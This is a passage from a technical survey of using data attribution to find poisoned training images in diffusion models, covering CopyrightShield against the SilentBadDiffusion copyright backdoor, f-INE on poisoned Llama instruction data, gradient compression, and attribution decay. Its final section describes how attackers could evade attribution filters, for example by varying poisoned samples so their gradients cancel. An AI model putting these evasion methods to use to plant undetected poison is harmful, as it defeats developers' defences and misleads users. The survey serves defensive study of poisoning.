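When a diffusion model copies something, the copy tends to appear where the original was in the training image, which Guo and colleagues call spatial similarity. To test this, they trained one model on images all transformed in the same way and another on images with random orientations, leaving the captions unchanged. The first model reproduced the training content with the transformation applied. The second copied much less, and its copies had no consistent position. The evidence consists of example pictures, but the result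 is plausible because an element is harder to memorize when its position varies across images.

A detector can use this regularity. A whole SilentBadDiffusion sample scores below the SSCD limit for a copy, but its eyes alone should score much higher when compared with the eyes in the same place in the protected picture. Guo and colleagues show four poisoned images with ordinary SSCD scores between 0.41 and 0.49. Their 2024 method, which compares parts of the images, scores the same four between 0.62 and 0.91.

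### From a similarity score to an attribution score

The 2024 method starts with the phrases in the trigger prompt. For each phrase, a model called GroundingDINO finds the matching object in a training image, and the Segment Anything Model (SAM) traces its outline. The method then measures how far this region overlaps with the corresponding region of the protected picture. It uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that both regions cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Two 10×10-pixel squares that are two pixels apart horizontally share 80 pixels and cover 120 together, so their IoU is 0.67. The score is

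$$\text{poison score}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if IoU}<0.3\\ \text{IoU}\times\text{SSCD} & \text{if IoU}>0.3\end{cases}$$

An image scores 0.40 when the two regions have an IoU of 0.67 and an SSCD similarity of 0.6. The calculation doesn't use the diffusion model.

The 2025 method does use the model, and needs an infringing picture $x_0$ that the model has generated. It works as follows:

1. For each phrase in the trigger prompt, SAM marks the matching region of $x_0$. These regions form a mask that hides the rest of the image.
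2. An objective function, $f_{\text{spatial}}$, measures the SSCD similarity between the training image $z_i$ and $x_0$ within the mask.
3. The method computes the training gradient of $z_i$, shrinks it by random projection, and uses TRAK's kernel matrix to estimate how the sample changed the model's parameters.
4. It multiplies this estimated change by the gradient of $f_{\text{spatial}}$ to get the sample's attribution score.
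5. It normalizes the scores and flags every sample above a threshold.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\tau_c(z_i,x_0)=\nabla_\theta f_{\text{spatial}}(z_i,x_0;\theta)^{\top}\,\Delta\theta(z_i),\qquad \Delta\theta(z_i)=P\,(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}P^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta^*)$$

where $P$ is the random projection matrix, $L$ is the training loss, and $\Phi$ contains the shrunken gradients of all the training samples. An image should score high if training on it made the copied parts of the output more similar to it.

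It is unclear how the first factor can be anything other than zero. The SSCD similarity between two finished pictures does not depend on the diffusion model's parameters, so its gradient is zero, and every attribution score would be zero too. To avoid this, the method would have to treat the output as a function of the parameters, since a slightly different model would have generated a slightly different picture. The chain rule then gives

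$$\nabla_\theta f_{\text{spatial}}=\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial f_{\text{spatial}}}{\partial x_0}$$

Computing this requires backpropagating through SSCD, the image decoder and all the denoising steps. This is possible but takes a lot of computation, and the program would have to repeat the backward pass for each training image because the similarity also depends on that image. TRAK needs to compute the query's gradient only once. Estimating the finished picture from a single denoising step, as Journey TRAK does, would take less computation.

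The supplement by Guo and colleagues does not settle the question. It names the SSCD model they used, but the relevant line of the algorithm has only the comment "Compute the gradient of objective function". The accompanying proof does not mention SSCD. It derives TRAK's formula for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, and extends it by treating a larger model as linear in its parameters. As written, the algorithm also draws a new random projection for every training sample, which would make their gradients impossible to compare, but this is probably a slip in the write-up. The supplement links to the code, which should show what the program computes.

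Georgiev and colleagues avoided the problem when they restricted attribution to a patch of an image, because they masked the denoising loss, which does depend on the parameters. CopyrightShield could have used the same masked loss with SAM's regions instead of hand-drawn ones.

### How many poisoned images it finds

Guo and colleagues tested two scenarios. In one, a company fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on captioned pictures of Pokémon, and the protected picture comes from the same collection. In the other, the protected picture comes from Midjourney and the clean data from COYO, a large set of captioned images from the web. They ran each scenario 20 times, with a different protected picture each time, at poison rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. Most of the experiments used version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion.

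The datasets are small. The Pokémon set has 832 clean images, so the three poison rates correspond to about 44, 92 and 147 poisoned images.

Across the two scenarios, CopyrightShield had an average F1 of 0.665. On Pokémon at a 10% poison rate, Guo and colleagues compared it with three general attribution methods:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.443 |
| Journey TRAK | 0.479 |
| D-TRAK | 0.534 |
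| CopyrightShield | 0.671 |

With an F1 of 0.671, CopyrightShield would find about 60 of the 100 poisoned images in a dataset of 1,000, and would also flag about 18 of the 900 clean images. Roughly three in four flagged images would be poisoned. That precision is far better than Delta-Influence's on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the poison here is also much more common.

The same detector would be less precise at lower poison rates. Flagging 18 of 900 clean images is a false-positive rate of 2%. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* found that 118 poisoned images among 60,000 clean ones could still produce occasional copies. With the same error rates on that dataset, CopyrightShield would find about 71 of the 118 poisoned images and wrongly flag 1,200 clean ones, for a precision near 6%.

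Flagging every image in this dataset would give an F1 of only 0.18, so even plain TRAK picks up a real signal from the poison. This is encouraging because most tests of the three general methods on diffusion models use clean data. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced D-TRAK, could not satisfactorily explain why it outperforms TRAK, but the advantage seems to carry over to poisoned data. Journey TRAK did slightly better than TRAK here, although it did worse in Lin and colleagues' tests against real retraining.

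These differences may partly reflect the choice of cutoff. Guo and colleagues write that they set the threshold for all three methods to 0.3 "in LDS". They presumably mean the attribution scores, because the LDS is a correlation calculated for an attribution method as a whole, not for each training sample. But the methods use different functions, so their scores can be on different scales. A cutoff of 0.3 could work well for D-TRAK and badly for TRAK even if both ranked the samples equally well. Comparing precision and recall at every cutoff would be fairer.

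CopyrightShield's own threshold is also uncertain, because Guo and colleagues give 0.25 in one place and 0.35 in another. In the 2024 version, they chose 0.25 after measuring precision, recall and F1 at three thresholds. A company could not do this without knowing which images are poisoned.

### How much of this is due to attribution

CopyrightShield has two advantages over the general attribution methods that have nothing to do with attribution. It knows which features the attacker copied, and it looks for them with a copy detector. The 2024 version has both advantages but no attribution scores. Its F1 on Pokémon at a 10% poison rate was 0.675, practically the same as the later version's:

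| Version | Poisoned images found, of 100 | Clean images flagged, of 900 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, similarity only | 79 | 55 | 0.675 |
| 2025, with attribution | 60 | 18 | 0.671 |

The newer version raises fewer false alarms but misses almost twice as many poisoned images, which a stricter threshold alone could explain. Given these figures, nearly all of the improvement over D-TRAK could come from the masks and the similarity measure, with little or none from the gradients.

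The 2024 results also have problems, so this comparison is only suggestive. The reported recall rises from 55% at a threshold of 0.2 to 97% at 0.3, but raising the threshold can't increase recall, because the detector flags fewer samples. Guo and colleagues may have swapped the columns, which would not affect the comparison above because it uses the middle value. The reported precision is also identical at poison rates of 5% and 15% for all three thresholds, although precision normally rises as poison becomes more common. The abstract gives 0.709 as the average F1, but that is the best single result, and the average at the chosen threshold is 0.683.

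A caption search is much simpler than either version and might do better. According to the supplement, CopyrightShield uses the trigger prompt to segment the poisoned samples. Searching the captions for phrases from that prompt should find nearly all of the poison unless the attacker varied the wording. Common phrases such as "red eyes" would cause false alarms, but "sharp scythe arms", from one of the prompts in the supplement, would cause few. Guo and colleagues compared their detector with attribution methods but not with a caption search, so it is unclear whether it improves on one.

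### Retraining with a penalty

CopyrightShield does not simply delete the flagged images. It trains the model with an extra term in the loss that is meant to stop it from memorizing them. In the 2024 version, every flagged image had the same weight:

$$L = L_0+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{mse}}\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,y,t),\ \varepsilon(z_{d}^{\,i},t)\big)$$

Here $L_0$ is the ordinary training loss, $N$ is the number of flagged images, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, and $\varepsilon(z_{d}^{\,i},t)$ stands for flagged image $i$ in the latent space. The formula is puzzling because minimizing it would pull the model's output towards the flagged images, while Guo and colleagues say the defence pushes it away from them. The 2025 version replaces the fixed weight with one that depends on the attribution score, so the images most likely to be poisoned have the largest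 effect.

They generated 100 pictures with the trigger prompt and measured the share with an SSCD score above 0.5 against the protected picture, which they call the copyright infringement rate. They also recorded the first-attack epoch, the number of passes through the training data before the model first produced such a picture. On average, the defence lowered the infringement rate by 56.7% and delayed the first successful attack by 115.2%.

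For Pokémon at a 10% poison rate, the infringement rate fell from 65% to 30.5%, which is still far higher than an attacker needs for a lawsuit. The delay also offers little protection, unless the company happens to stop training before the attack starts to work.

An ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method to see what it contributes, compared the score-based penalty with three fixed weights:

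| Penalty | Pokémon: infringement rate | Pokémon: first-attack epoch | COYO and Midjourney: infringement rate | COYO and Midjourney: first-attack epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, λ = 0.05 | 33.9% | 76.31 | 23.7% | 78.25 |
| Fixed, λ = 0.1 | 31.8% | 84.13 | 24.9% | 83.66 |
| Fixed, λ = 0.15 | 35.2% | 74.26 | 29.8% | 75.59 |
| Score-based | 30.5% | 85.93 | 21.7% | 86.42 |

The score-based penalty was best on every measure, but by small margins. Guo and colleagues report a 12.8% relative improvement in the infringement rate for COYO and Midjourney compared with a weight of 0.1. A weight of 0.05 gave a lower infringement rate than 0.1, and the improvement over it is 8.4%.

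No version of the penalty brought the infringement rate on Pokémon below 30%, probably because the penalty applies only to flagged images and the model still trains on the poisoned images the detector missed. Earlier tests of SilentBadDiffusion support this explanation. With only half of the poisoned images, the attack kept 44% of its original success rate, and with 30% of them it kept 24%. Under CopyrightShield, which missed about 40% of the poisoned images, the attack kept 47%, so deleting the flagged images might have worked at least as well as the penalty.

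However, the missed images may not be the whole explanation. The Pokémon results for a fixed weight of 0.1 are identical to those in the 2024 version, so Guo and colleagues probably carried them over. The older detector found 79 of every 100 poisoned images and the newer one finds 60, yet the infringement rate was no lower with the older one. If catching 19 more in every 100 made no difference, the penalty may not neutralize the images it does act on. Retraining once without the flagged images and once without any poison would separate the two causes.

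### An unusually strong attack

The defence's benefit also depends on how well the attack works without it. Three groups report very different success rates for SilentBadDiffusion on the Pokémon data, although they all use the same SSCD limit.

| Infringement rate on Pokémon | 5% poison | 10% poison | 15% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, no defence | 9.1% | 32.9% | 37.3% |
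| Yang and colleagues, no defence | 6.6% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Guo and colleagues (2024 version), no defence | 59.3% | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Guo and colleagues (2024 version), with defence | 27.4% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

At a 10% poison rate, the attack works about as well against CopyrightShield as it did in its developers' tests without a defence. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on CopyrightShield, it did less than half as well. The choice of protected pictures may explain some of the gap, since some are much easier to copy than others. The gap may also arise because the 2024 version took the best-performing model from 100 epochs of training, while *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* measured the rate after fine-tuning had finished. The relative reduction of about half may still be right, but the absolute rates are a poor guide to how often an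 attacked model would infringe in practice.

The 2024 version also tested five versions of Stable Diffusion. The defence cut the infringement rate by 40% on version 1.1 and by about 51% on version 1.4, and Guo and colleagues conclude that it works better on more capable models. But even with the defence, the more capable version 1.4 had a higher infringement rate (31.8%) than version 1.1 (10.8%). The first-attack epochs in this test are hard to interpret because the figure for version 1.1 is 112.79, although training stopped at epoch 100.

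Guo and colleagues report that CopyrightShield is about 25% more effective than the best existing backdoor defences. They compared it with T2IShield, which checks for distorted cross-attention, and TERD, which reconstructs triggers hidden in the starting noise. Neither was designed for an attack whose trigger is an ordinary list of phrases, so we should expect CopyrightShield, which was built for that attack, to do better.

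### When a company could use it

CopyrightShield needs the trigger prompt and an infringing picture, and the attacker has good reason to keep both secret until the model is in use. The company would most likely get them during the lawsuit, when the attacker presents the picture as evidence. The detector could then help show that someone had planted the copied features, but too late to prevent the infringement.

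Guo and colleagues similarly propose tracing flagged images to their source, which they call infringement feature inversion, to help decide who is liable. False alarms matter more than missed images for this purpose. At the error rates above, nearly a quarter of the flagged images would be clean, so a company would need other evidence before accusing anyone who had supplied a flagged image.

The method also depends heavily on the type of attack. In the dog example, the model draws new cats instead of copying one picture, so a copy detector has nothing to match. Jang and colleagues' Silent Branding attack has no trigger phrases to segment, and its logo has no fixed position.

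Guo and colleagues tested CopyrightShield against only one attack, SilentBadDiffusion. They acknowledge that they don't know how well the method works on newer copyright attacks or on real protected pictures. Yang and colleagues published a newer copyright attack in 2025 and cite CopyrightShield, but they did not test their attack against it. No independent group appears to have replicated the detection results.

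Newer defences for image generators mostly examine prompts instead of training data. The method in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* learns how a noisy image normally changes from one denoising step to the next, and flags prompts that cause unusual changes. To find the words responsible, it replaces words in the prompt with others that carry little meaning. If this worked on SilentBadDiffusion, it could supply the trigger phrases that CopyrightShield needs without waiting for a lawsuit. But it could only find them once an attacker had entered the trigger prompt, so the company would have to monitor what users type.

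## How far attribution scores can be trusted: randomness, cost and dataset size

A company that runs a detector such as CopyrightShield computes scores from one trained model, but training on the same files in a different order would have produced a slightly different model and different scores. Computing scores for a large dataset also takes a lot of compute, and recent work suggests that as the dataset grows, each training image affects the model less, which makes its effect harder to detect. These problems arise even if no attacker is trying to hide anything.

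### Scores that change from run to run

*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. One of these images got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn each selected noticeably different sets of influential images from one training run to the next.

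Averaging over many training runs reduces the effect of randomness, but it can hide differences that matter. Suppose that removing one sample always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the rest. Both have the same average effect, but a developer who retrains once should remove the first sample, while one who retrains many times and keeps the best model should remove the second.

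Panda and colleagues therefore define influence through a hypothesis test. Imagine that the company trains many models with a certain sample and many without it, and measures each model's loss on the query. Someone who sees one of these losses has to guess whether the sample was in the training set. Let $\alpha$ be how often they wrongly conclude that it was absent, and $\beta$ how often they wrongly conclude that it was present. The influence of the sample is

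$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. If the sample makes no difference, a guesser who keeps $\alpha$ at 5% will have a $\beta$ of 95%, and $\mu$ is 0. If $\mu$ is 2, $\beta$ falls to 36%. One number is enough because training consists of a great many small steps, and Panda and colleagues prove that the combined effect of such steps approaches the difference between two normal curves.

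Training hundreds of models per sample is impractical, so the f-INE algorithm takes its measurements during a single training run. After each pass through the data, it compares the query's gradient with the gradients of a random batch that includes the sample, and with those of a batch that omits it. It subtracts a second model's measurements to remove the general trend, then looks for the cutoff that best separates the measurements with the sample from those without it. This is an approximation, because the model has trained on the sample in both cases.

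One test of f-INE used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The training data was LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instruction-following examples, with 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion added. Training on this data made the model's answers on both topics more negative. f-INE ranked more than 60% of the poisoned Biden instructions in its top 20%, where a random ranking would put 20% of them. LESS, a version of TracIn for language models that averages gradient similarities over the course of training, ranked 44% of them in its top 20%.

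The improvement is modest. A fifth of this dataset is a little over 200 instructions, of which about 30 would be poisoned and the rest false alarms. f-INE's scores were much steadier than LESS's, with 64% less relative variation across three training runs. On mislabeled digits, however, f-INE found almost exactly as many errors as TracIn, so steadier scores are not always more accurate.

An average can miss a poisoned sample's influence. In one example, a poisoned instruction asked for a story about Biden's childhood, and the answer was only faintly negative. The instruction's LESS score was 0.04, but its f-INE score was 2.64, in the top 10%. The readings with and without the instruction had similar averages, but one set had a long tail. Panda and colleagues did not test f-INE on diffusion models, where the noise and the timestep are further sources of randomness.

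### The timestep and the noise

Each time the training program uses an image, it picks a timestep at random. Xie and colleagues' adaptation of TracIn to diffusion models computes the image's gradient at that timestep. Gradients tend to be larger at late timesteps, where the image is mostly noise, so two nearly identical photographs can get very different scores if only one of them had a late timestep.

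The favoured images then appear to influence even unrelated images. In one test, a photograph of a nail on a white background ranked among the top influences on images of both a red building and a bottle. Dividing each gradient by its length largely corrects this bias, and it made the results for celebrity faces more specific.

A common check of attribution methods would not have exposed this bias. It measures each sample's influence on itself, which should be high for outliers. In Xie and colleagues' mixture of airplanes and handwritten zeros, zeros made up 88% of the 100 highest-scoring samples before the correction and 86% after. The outliers had large gradients anyway, so the timestep made little difference.

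Late timesteps still matter for detecting poison, because a false caption has the most effect there. The company should therefore keep them but use the same timesteps for every sample, as TID does. Averaging over more draws of noise also helps because it lowers the variance of the averages, and *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) reports that lower variance gives more stable influence rankings.

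Serrà and colleagues write that current attribution methods "lack reliability and robustness", which keeps people from using them. They were introducing their own method, MUCS, but their data support the criticism. Almost no two of the methods they compared shared more than 35% of their top-ranked samples. Some disagreement is harmless, because different sets of similar images can support the same output. But a company that wants a list of suspect files would get a substantially different list from each method.

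Combining the methods does not reliably improve results. It helped on MS-COCO, but on CIFAR-10, adding six weaker methods to MUCS lowered its score from 0.897 to 0.834 (a score of 0.5 is no better than random removal).

### Compressing the gradients

f-INE used gradients from 100 saved copies of the model, and even one copy is a problem for a large generator. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has about two billion parameters, so the gradient of one training sample at one timestep takes up more than 7 gigabytes. Lin, Lao and Zhao (2024), in *DMin*, calculate that storing gradients at five timesteps for 9,288 samples would take 339 terabytes. Random projection, as in TRAK, would shrink them, but the projection matrix would itself take up 238 terabytes.

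DMin scales each gradient to length one and then compresses it in four steps:

1. It adds zeros to the end so that the gradient divides evenly into groups.
2. It shuffles the entries, using the same shuffle for every gradient.
3. It flips the sign of about half the entries, again using the same random choice every time.
4. It adds up the entries in each group and keeps only the sums.

For example, suppose the shuffled gradient is (2, −1, 3, 0, 1, 4) and the method flips the signs of the second and fourth entries. The result is (2, 1, 3, 0, 1, 4), and adding up groups of three gives (6, 5). When DMin takes the inner product of two compressed gradients, matching entries have the same sign flips, so the flips cancel. Products of unrelated entries have random signs and tend to cancel one another. The inner product therefore stays roughly the same as before compression, and the program has to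 store only the shuffle and the signs.

With 4,096 sums per timestep, each sample takes up 80 kilobytes and the whole dataset 726 megabytes. Scoring every sample for one generated image takes about 10 seconds. A nearest-neighbour index finds similar vectors without comparing them all, so if the company only wants the top five samples, it can get them in 0.009 seconds.

Lin, Lao and Zhao were able to compare compressed and full gradients on a version of the model fine-tuned with LoRA, and compression reduced accuracy only slightly. With full gradients, 91% of the top five training images for a generated flower were also flowers, compared with 90% with compressed gradients. Results were more sensitive to the amount of compression on a small generator of handwritten digits, where the share of top-five images from the right class was 44% with 4,096 sums and 80% with 65,536.

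The test behind these figures is weak because it counts a training image as influential if it belongs to the same category as the output, and nobody retrained a model to check. The comparison with other methods also looks unreliable, because a search by CLIP similarity supposedly found no flowers when given pictures of flowers. The test is close to useless for judging how well attribution finds poison. If a Nightshade picture of a dog made the model generate a cat, the test would count tracing the cat to that picture as an error.

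The gradients still have to be computed before they can be compressed, which took 330 GPU-hours for the 9,288 samples. At the same rate, a million samples would take about 35,500 GPU-hours, nearly a quarter of the estimated time for training the first Stable Diffusion. The 600 million images in LAION-Aesthetic would take about 21 million GPU-hours. The stored gradients are also specific to one model, so a company that removes suspected samples and retrains has to compute them all again before it can look for more.

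### Training a fast imitation of a slow method

In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) use a slow attribution method to train a fast one. The slow method, AbU+, is their earlier unlearning method, with EK-FAC used to approximate the loss's curvature. AbU+ takes more than two hours per query on about 100,000 images.

The researchers generated 5,000 pictures and used AbU+ to rank the 10,000 nearest neighbours of each. They then trained a small network to turn the DINO features of an image and the CLIP features of its caption into a new vector, so that the training samples AbU+ ranked higher would have vectors closer to the query's. Once every training sample has a vector, attribution is an ordinary similarity search.

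To test the result, they removed the 500 or 4,000 top-ranked images for each query, retrained the model, and measured how much its loss on the query had risen:

| Method | Time per query | Storage | Rise in loss, 500 removed (thousandths) | Rise in loss, 4,000 removed (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | – | – | 3.51 | 3.47 |
| DINO and CLIP text features, no training | 18.6 ms | 578 MB | 4.88 | 8.02 |
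| Fast imitation of AbU+ | 18.7 ms | 354 MB | 5.28 | 9.35 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 30 GB | 5.44 | 9.59 |
| AbU+ | 2.28 hours | 1.9 GB | 5.83 | 10.70 |

The imitation is about 2,500 times as fast as D-TRAK and more than 400,000 times as fast as AbU+. Measured against random removal, it keeps 76% to 81% of AbU+'s effect. The same features keep about 60% without the extra training, so most of the result comes from plain similarity.

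Wang and colleagues also applied the method to Stable Diffusion, with training images from LAION-400M. Retraining that model was not feasible, so they only checked whether the method, which imitates AbU+, predicts AbU+'s ranking. They did not test whether that ranking is right. Serrà and colleagues found the earlier version of AbU+ barely better than random removal on their own models, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a method trained to imitate another also reproduces its failures.

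They also point out that the imitation learns only the order of the samples, not the size of each one's influence. This is a serious limitation for detecting poison, because FIT and Delta-Influence both require the size of the scores.

Nightshade would probably defeat the DINO-based imitation as well, because DINO would represent the altered photograph as a dog and the network doesn't use the generator's encoding of it. TIDE, Liu and colleagues' imitation of TID, might do better because it builds its vectors from the diffusion model's own activations. These vectors can have as few as 768 numbers, and a query also takes milliseconds. No one appears to have tested either imitation on poisoned data.

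### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, argue that better methods will not solve the problem, because in a large dataset there may be no single image to find. Their paper, which *Nature Communications* published in August 2026, measures how much a generated picture can change when the model loses one unit of its training data. A unit may be one image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. The counterfactual radius of a picture $y$ is the largest change that removing any one unit can cause:

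$$\mathrm{CR}(y)=\max_i\, d(y,\,y_{-i})$$

Here $y_{-i}$ is the picture the model would have generated from the same prompt and noise without unit $i$, and $d$ is the distance between the two pictures. If the radius is close to zero, no single unit was necessary for the picture.

Computing the radius exactly would normally require retraining once for every unit. Dai and Gifford avoid this with a diffusion ensemble, which they described earlier in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). They train several diffusion models on different parts of the data and average the models' predictions at every denoising step. To remove a unit, they drop every model trained on it.

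This works only if dropping those models does not remove any other unit completely. Dai and Gifford ensure this by giving each unit its own codeword, which determines the models it goes to. With four models, for example, up to six units could each go to a different pair. Removing the unit that went to models 1 and 2 leaves models 3 and 4, and every other unit went to at least one of those. Twenty models provide enough codewords for 184,756 units.

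They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven datasets, including handwritten digits, celebrity faces and paintings. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following an inverse power law:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CR}}\approx c\,N^{-k}$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $c$ and $k$ are positive constants. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in the data shrinks the radius by the same factor. The fit was good when they measured distance in pixels ($R^2=0.85$) and looser when they used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP ($R^2=0.59$). Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay.

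Because an ensemble is an unusual kind of model, the result was also checked by ordinary retraining on sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits. For each set, one model was trained on all the images and one on each version with a single image left out, making 1,282 models in all. The radius was again significantly smaller for the larger set. This shows that the ensembles did not create the effect, but it does not confirm the power law for large datasets.

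Attribution decay also makes visual similarity a worse guide to which training samples influenced an image. An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture whose nearest match was a painting credited to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's works changed the picture significantly. For an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, the nearest match was by Thomas Jones, and removing all of his works left the picture almost the same.

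Dai and Gifford conclude that tracing an output to one image, person or artist is practically impossible for today's generators. This conclusion extrapolates far beyond their experiments, since commercial models train on up to a billion images. They also allow for exceptions, because even very large models occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly. Still, their result explains how attribution methods can do well in published tests, which remove hundreds or thousands of images at once, even though single images hardly matter.

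### What decay means for poison

Dai and Gifford did not test poisoned data, so what their results mean for a defender is an inference. Removing a single poisoned file would probably have a tiny effect, since the other mismatched pairs would still lead the model to produce the cat. The company therefore could not show that the cat depended on any one file.

The decay should not apply to the poisoned files as a group. Dai and Gifford suspect that it comes from redundancy, meaning that the model can learn from other images whatever it learns from one. The mismatched pairs are redundant with one another, but the model cannot learn to draw a cat for "dog" from the clean data. As long as the attack works, removing all the pairs should make the model draw dogs again, however large the dataset is. The Nightshade experiments come close to showing this for a million images, since models trained with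 500 mismatched pairs usually drew the wrong thing and clean models seldom did.

One of Dai and Gifford's experiments seems to show the opposite. They divided a set of handwritten digits into 96 groups, so each group was always about 1% of the data, and removing a group still had less effect as the dataset grew. But they formed the groups at random, so the other 95 groups contained much the same digits. One artist's works have more in common than a random group does, and although other artists' similar pictures can substitute for them, the clean data contains no such substitutes for mismatched pairs.

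This argument is weaker for some copyright attacks. If the protected picture shows a famous cartoon character, the clean data may already contain many drawings of it. The model might reproduce the character even after the company removes every SilentBadDiffusion sample.

A large joint effect also doesn't guarantee that an attribution method will find the files. The worked example for TRAK showed that adding similar poisoned samples lowers the score of each one. In a real model, random variation between training runs could easily be larger than these low scores.

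Researchers could test both parts of this inference by training models on 10,000, 100,000 and a million captioned images, each time adding enough mismatched pairs for the attack to succeed equally often. At each size, they could measure the pairs' joint effect by comparing a model trained with them to one trained without them. Diffusion ensembles could measure the effects of single poisoned files and of clean groups as large as the poisoned one. If the inference is right, the joint effect will stay about the same at every size, while the other two effects will shrink as the dataset grows.

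The researchers should also score all the files with TRAK or TID, using several training seeds, and record precision and recall at each size. If precision falls while the joint effect stays steady, the problem is scoring files one at a time, and defenders should look for ways to find and score groups of files.

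## How attackers can evade an attribution filter

The attackers in the previous sections did not try to avoid attribution. A more careful attacker would expect the company to score its training data and would design the poison to evade that scoring, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Nobody appears to have published one against an attribution filter for a diffusion model, so the evidence here comes from other kinds of model and from small calculations.

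The closest test on a diffusion model is in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), whose detector flags triggered prompts by looking for unusual attention to the token that marks the end of the prompt. The adaptive attacker edits the model's parameters to plant a backdoor while trying to keep attention to that token unchanged. This lowered the attack's success rate from 80% to 56%, but lowered the detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a triggered prompt above a harmless one, only from 86% to 83%. The attacker therefore lost more than they gained by trying to evade detection. Attribution has different weaknesses from attention, and an attacker who can only add training samples has different options from one who can edit parameters.

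An attribution filter works if poisoned samples stand out in the scores, the scores reflect the effect of removing a sample, nobody has tampered with the scores, and the defender has a bad output to use as a query. An attacker can try to break any of these conditions.

### Poison that does not stand out

The simplest evasion is to add more poison. In the earlier TRAK example with clean samples $a$ and $b$, extra copies of the poisoned sample $p$ lowered the score of each copy. With $n$ copies, each one scores $10/(20n+4)$:

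| Copies of $p$ | Score of each copy | Total for all copies | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.490 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.499 | 0.002 |

Adding more copies of a poisoned sample pushes each copy's score below a fixed cutoff, but it doesn't defeat a ranking, because each copy still scores 2.5 times as high as $b$. The cutoff in Hammoudeh and Lowd's FIT, which adjusts to the spread of the scores, should also still work unless the poison is very common. The copies' total score hardly changes, so a defender who could identify the copies and add up their scores would still see the signal.

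Any search for duplicates would expose exact copies without attribution, so an attacker would vary the samples. Suppose the model has a third parameter. Five of the ten poisoned samples have the gradient (2, 0, 2) and the other five have (2, 0, −2), while the third entry is zero for the clean samples and the query. The third entries cancel across the group, so together the samples change the model exactly as ten copies would. Their TRAK scores also stay at 0.049. But the cosine similarity between each poisoned sample and the query falls from 1 to 0.71, the same as $b$'s. A filter based on GAS, Hammoudeh and Lowd's renormalized score, could no longer distinguish the poisoned samples from $b$.

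Variation doesn't weaken the attack in this example because it cancels perfectly. It would probably weaken a real attack, since Shan and colleagues attribute Nightshade's strength to poisoned samples that all push in the same direction. A defender can also compute both kinds of score and inspect the samples that rank high on either.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, tested an adaptive attack on a filter that uses influence scores, though they studied language models that summarize text, not diffusion models. Their attacks alter the summaries in the training data, for example by reversing an article's sentiment or changing a fact. The filter estimates how strongly each training pair influences the model's loss on 1,000 clean documents and selects the top 20%. It then flags those that fail a content check, such as a positive article with a negative summary.

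In the adaptive version of the attack, a third of the poisoned samples have high influence, a third medium and a third low. At a 10% poison rate, the filter's recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, and its precision from 89.2% to 84.6%.

The true drop in recall may be much larger. The filter can only flag samples from the top 20% of the ranking, so its recall cannot exceed the share of the poison found there. Yet in one ordinary attack on the BART-Large model, the top 20% contained 86% of the poison and the reported recall was 93%. Thota and Nilizadeh may have counted only the poison that reached the content check. If the adaptive poison was spread evenly over the ranking, the top 20% would contain about a fifth of it, and the filter would miss the rest.

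They also audited the models without using the training data. The audit slightly changes the opening sentences of a document and measures how much more often the summary leaves them out. It still flagged the models trained on the adaptive poison, with an average score of 8.1 against a threshold of 7.5 and a clean average of 3.0. A similar audit of an image generator could alert the company to a problem but would not identify the poisoned files.

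The dog case should be harder for this kind of attacker. Thota and Nilizadeh measured influence on clean documents, and a sample can have little effect on those but still contribute a lot to a bad output. The company would use the cat as the query, so the attacker would have to reduce each sample's influence on the output the attack is meant to produce. The obvious way to do that is to spread the influence over more samples.

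### Scores that misjudge the effect of removal

The second weakness is that a score only approximates the effect of removing a sample. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) studies why influence functions tend to underestimate this effect when a model has many parameters relative to its training data.

An influence function treats the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss, as fixed when a sample is removed, even though each sample contributes to that curvature. If one sample contributes most of the curvature in some direction, removing it makes the loss much flatter in that direction, and the parameters move further than the influence function predicts.

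The rescaled influence function (RIF) uses the Hessian of the remaining data, $H_{-i}$:

$$\mathrm{RIF}_i = H_{-i}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

For simple models such as logistic regression, this requires no extra matrix inversion. It equals the ordinary influence function $\mathrm{IF}_i$ multiplied by a correction factor:

$$\mathrm{RIF}_i=\frac{\mathrm{IF}_i}{1-h_i}$$

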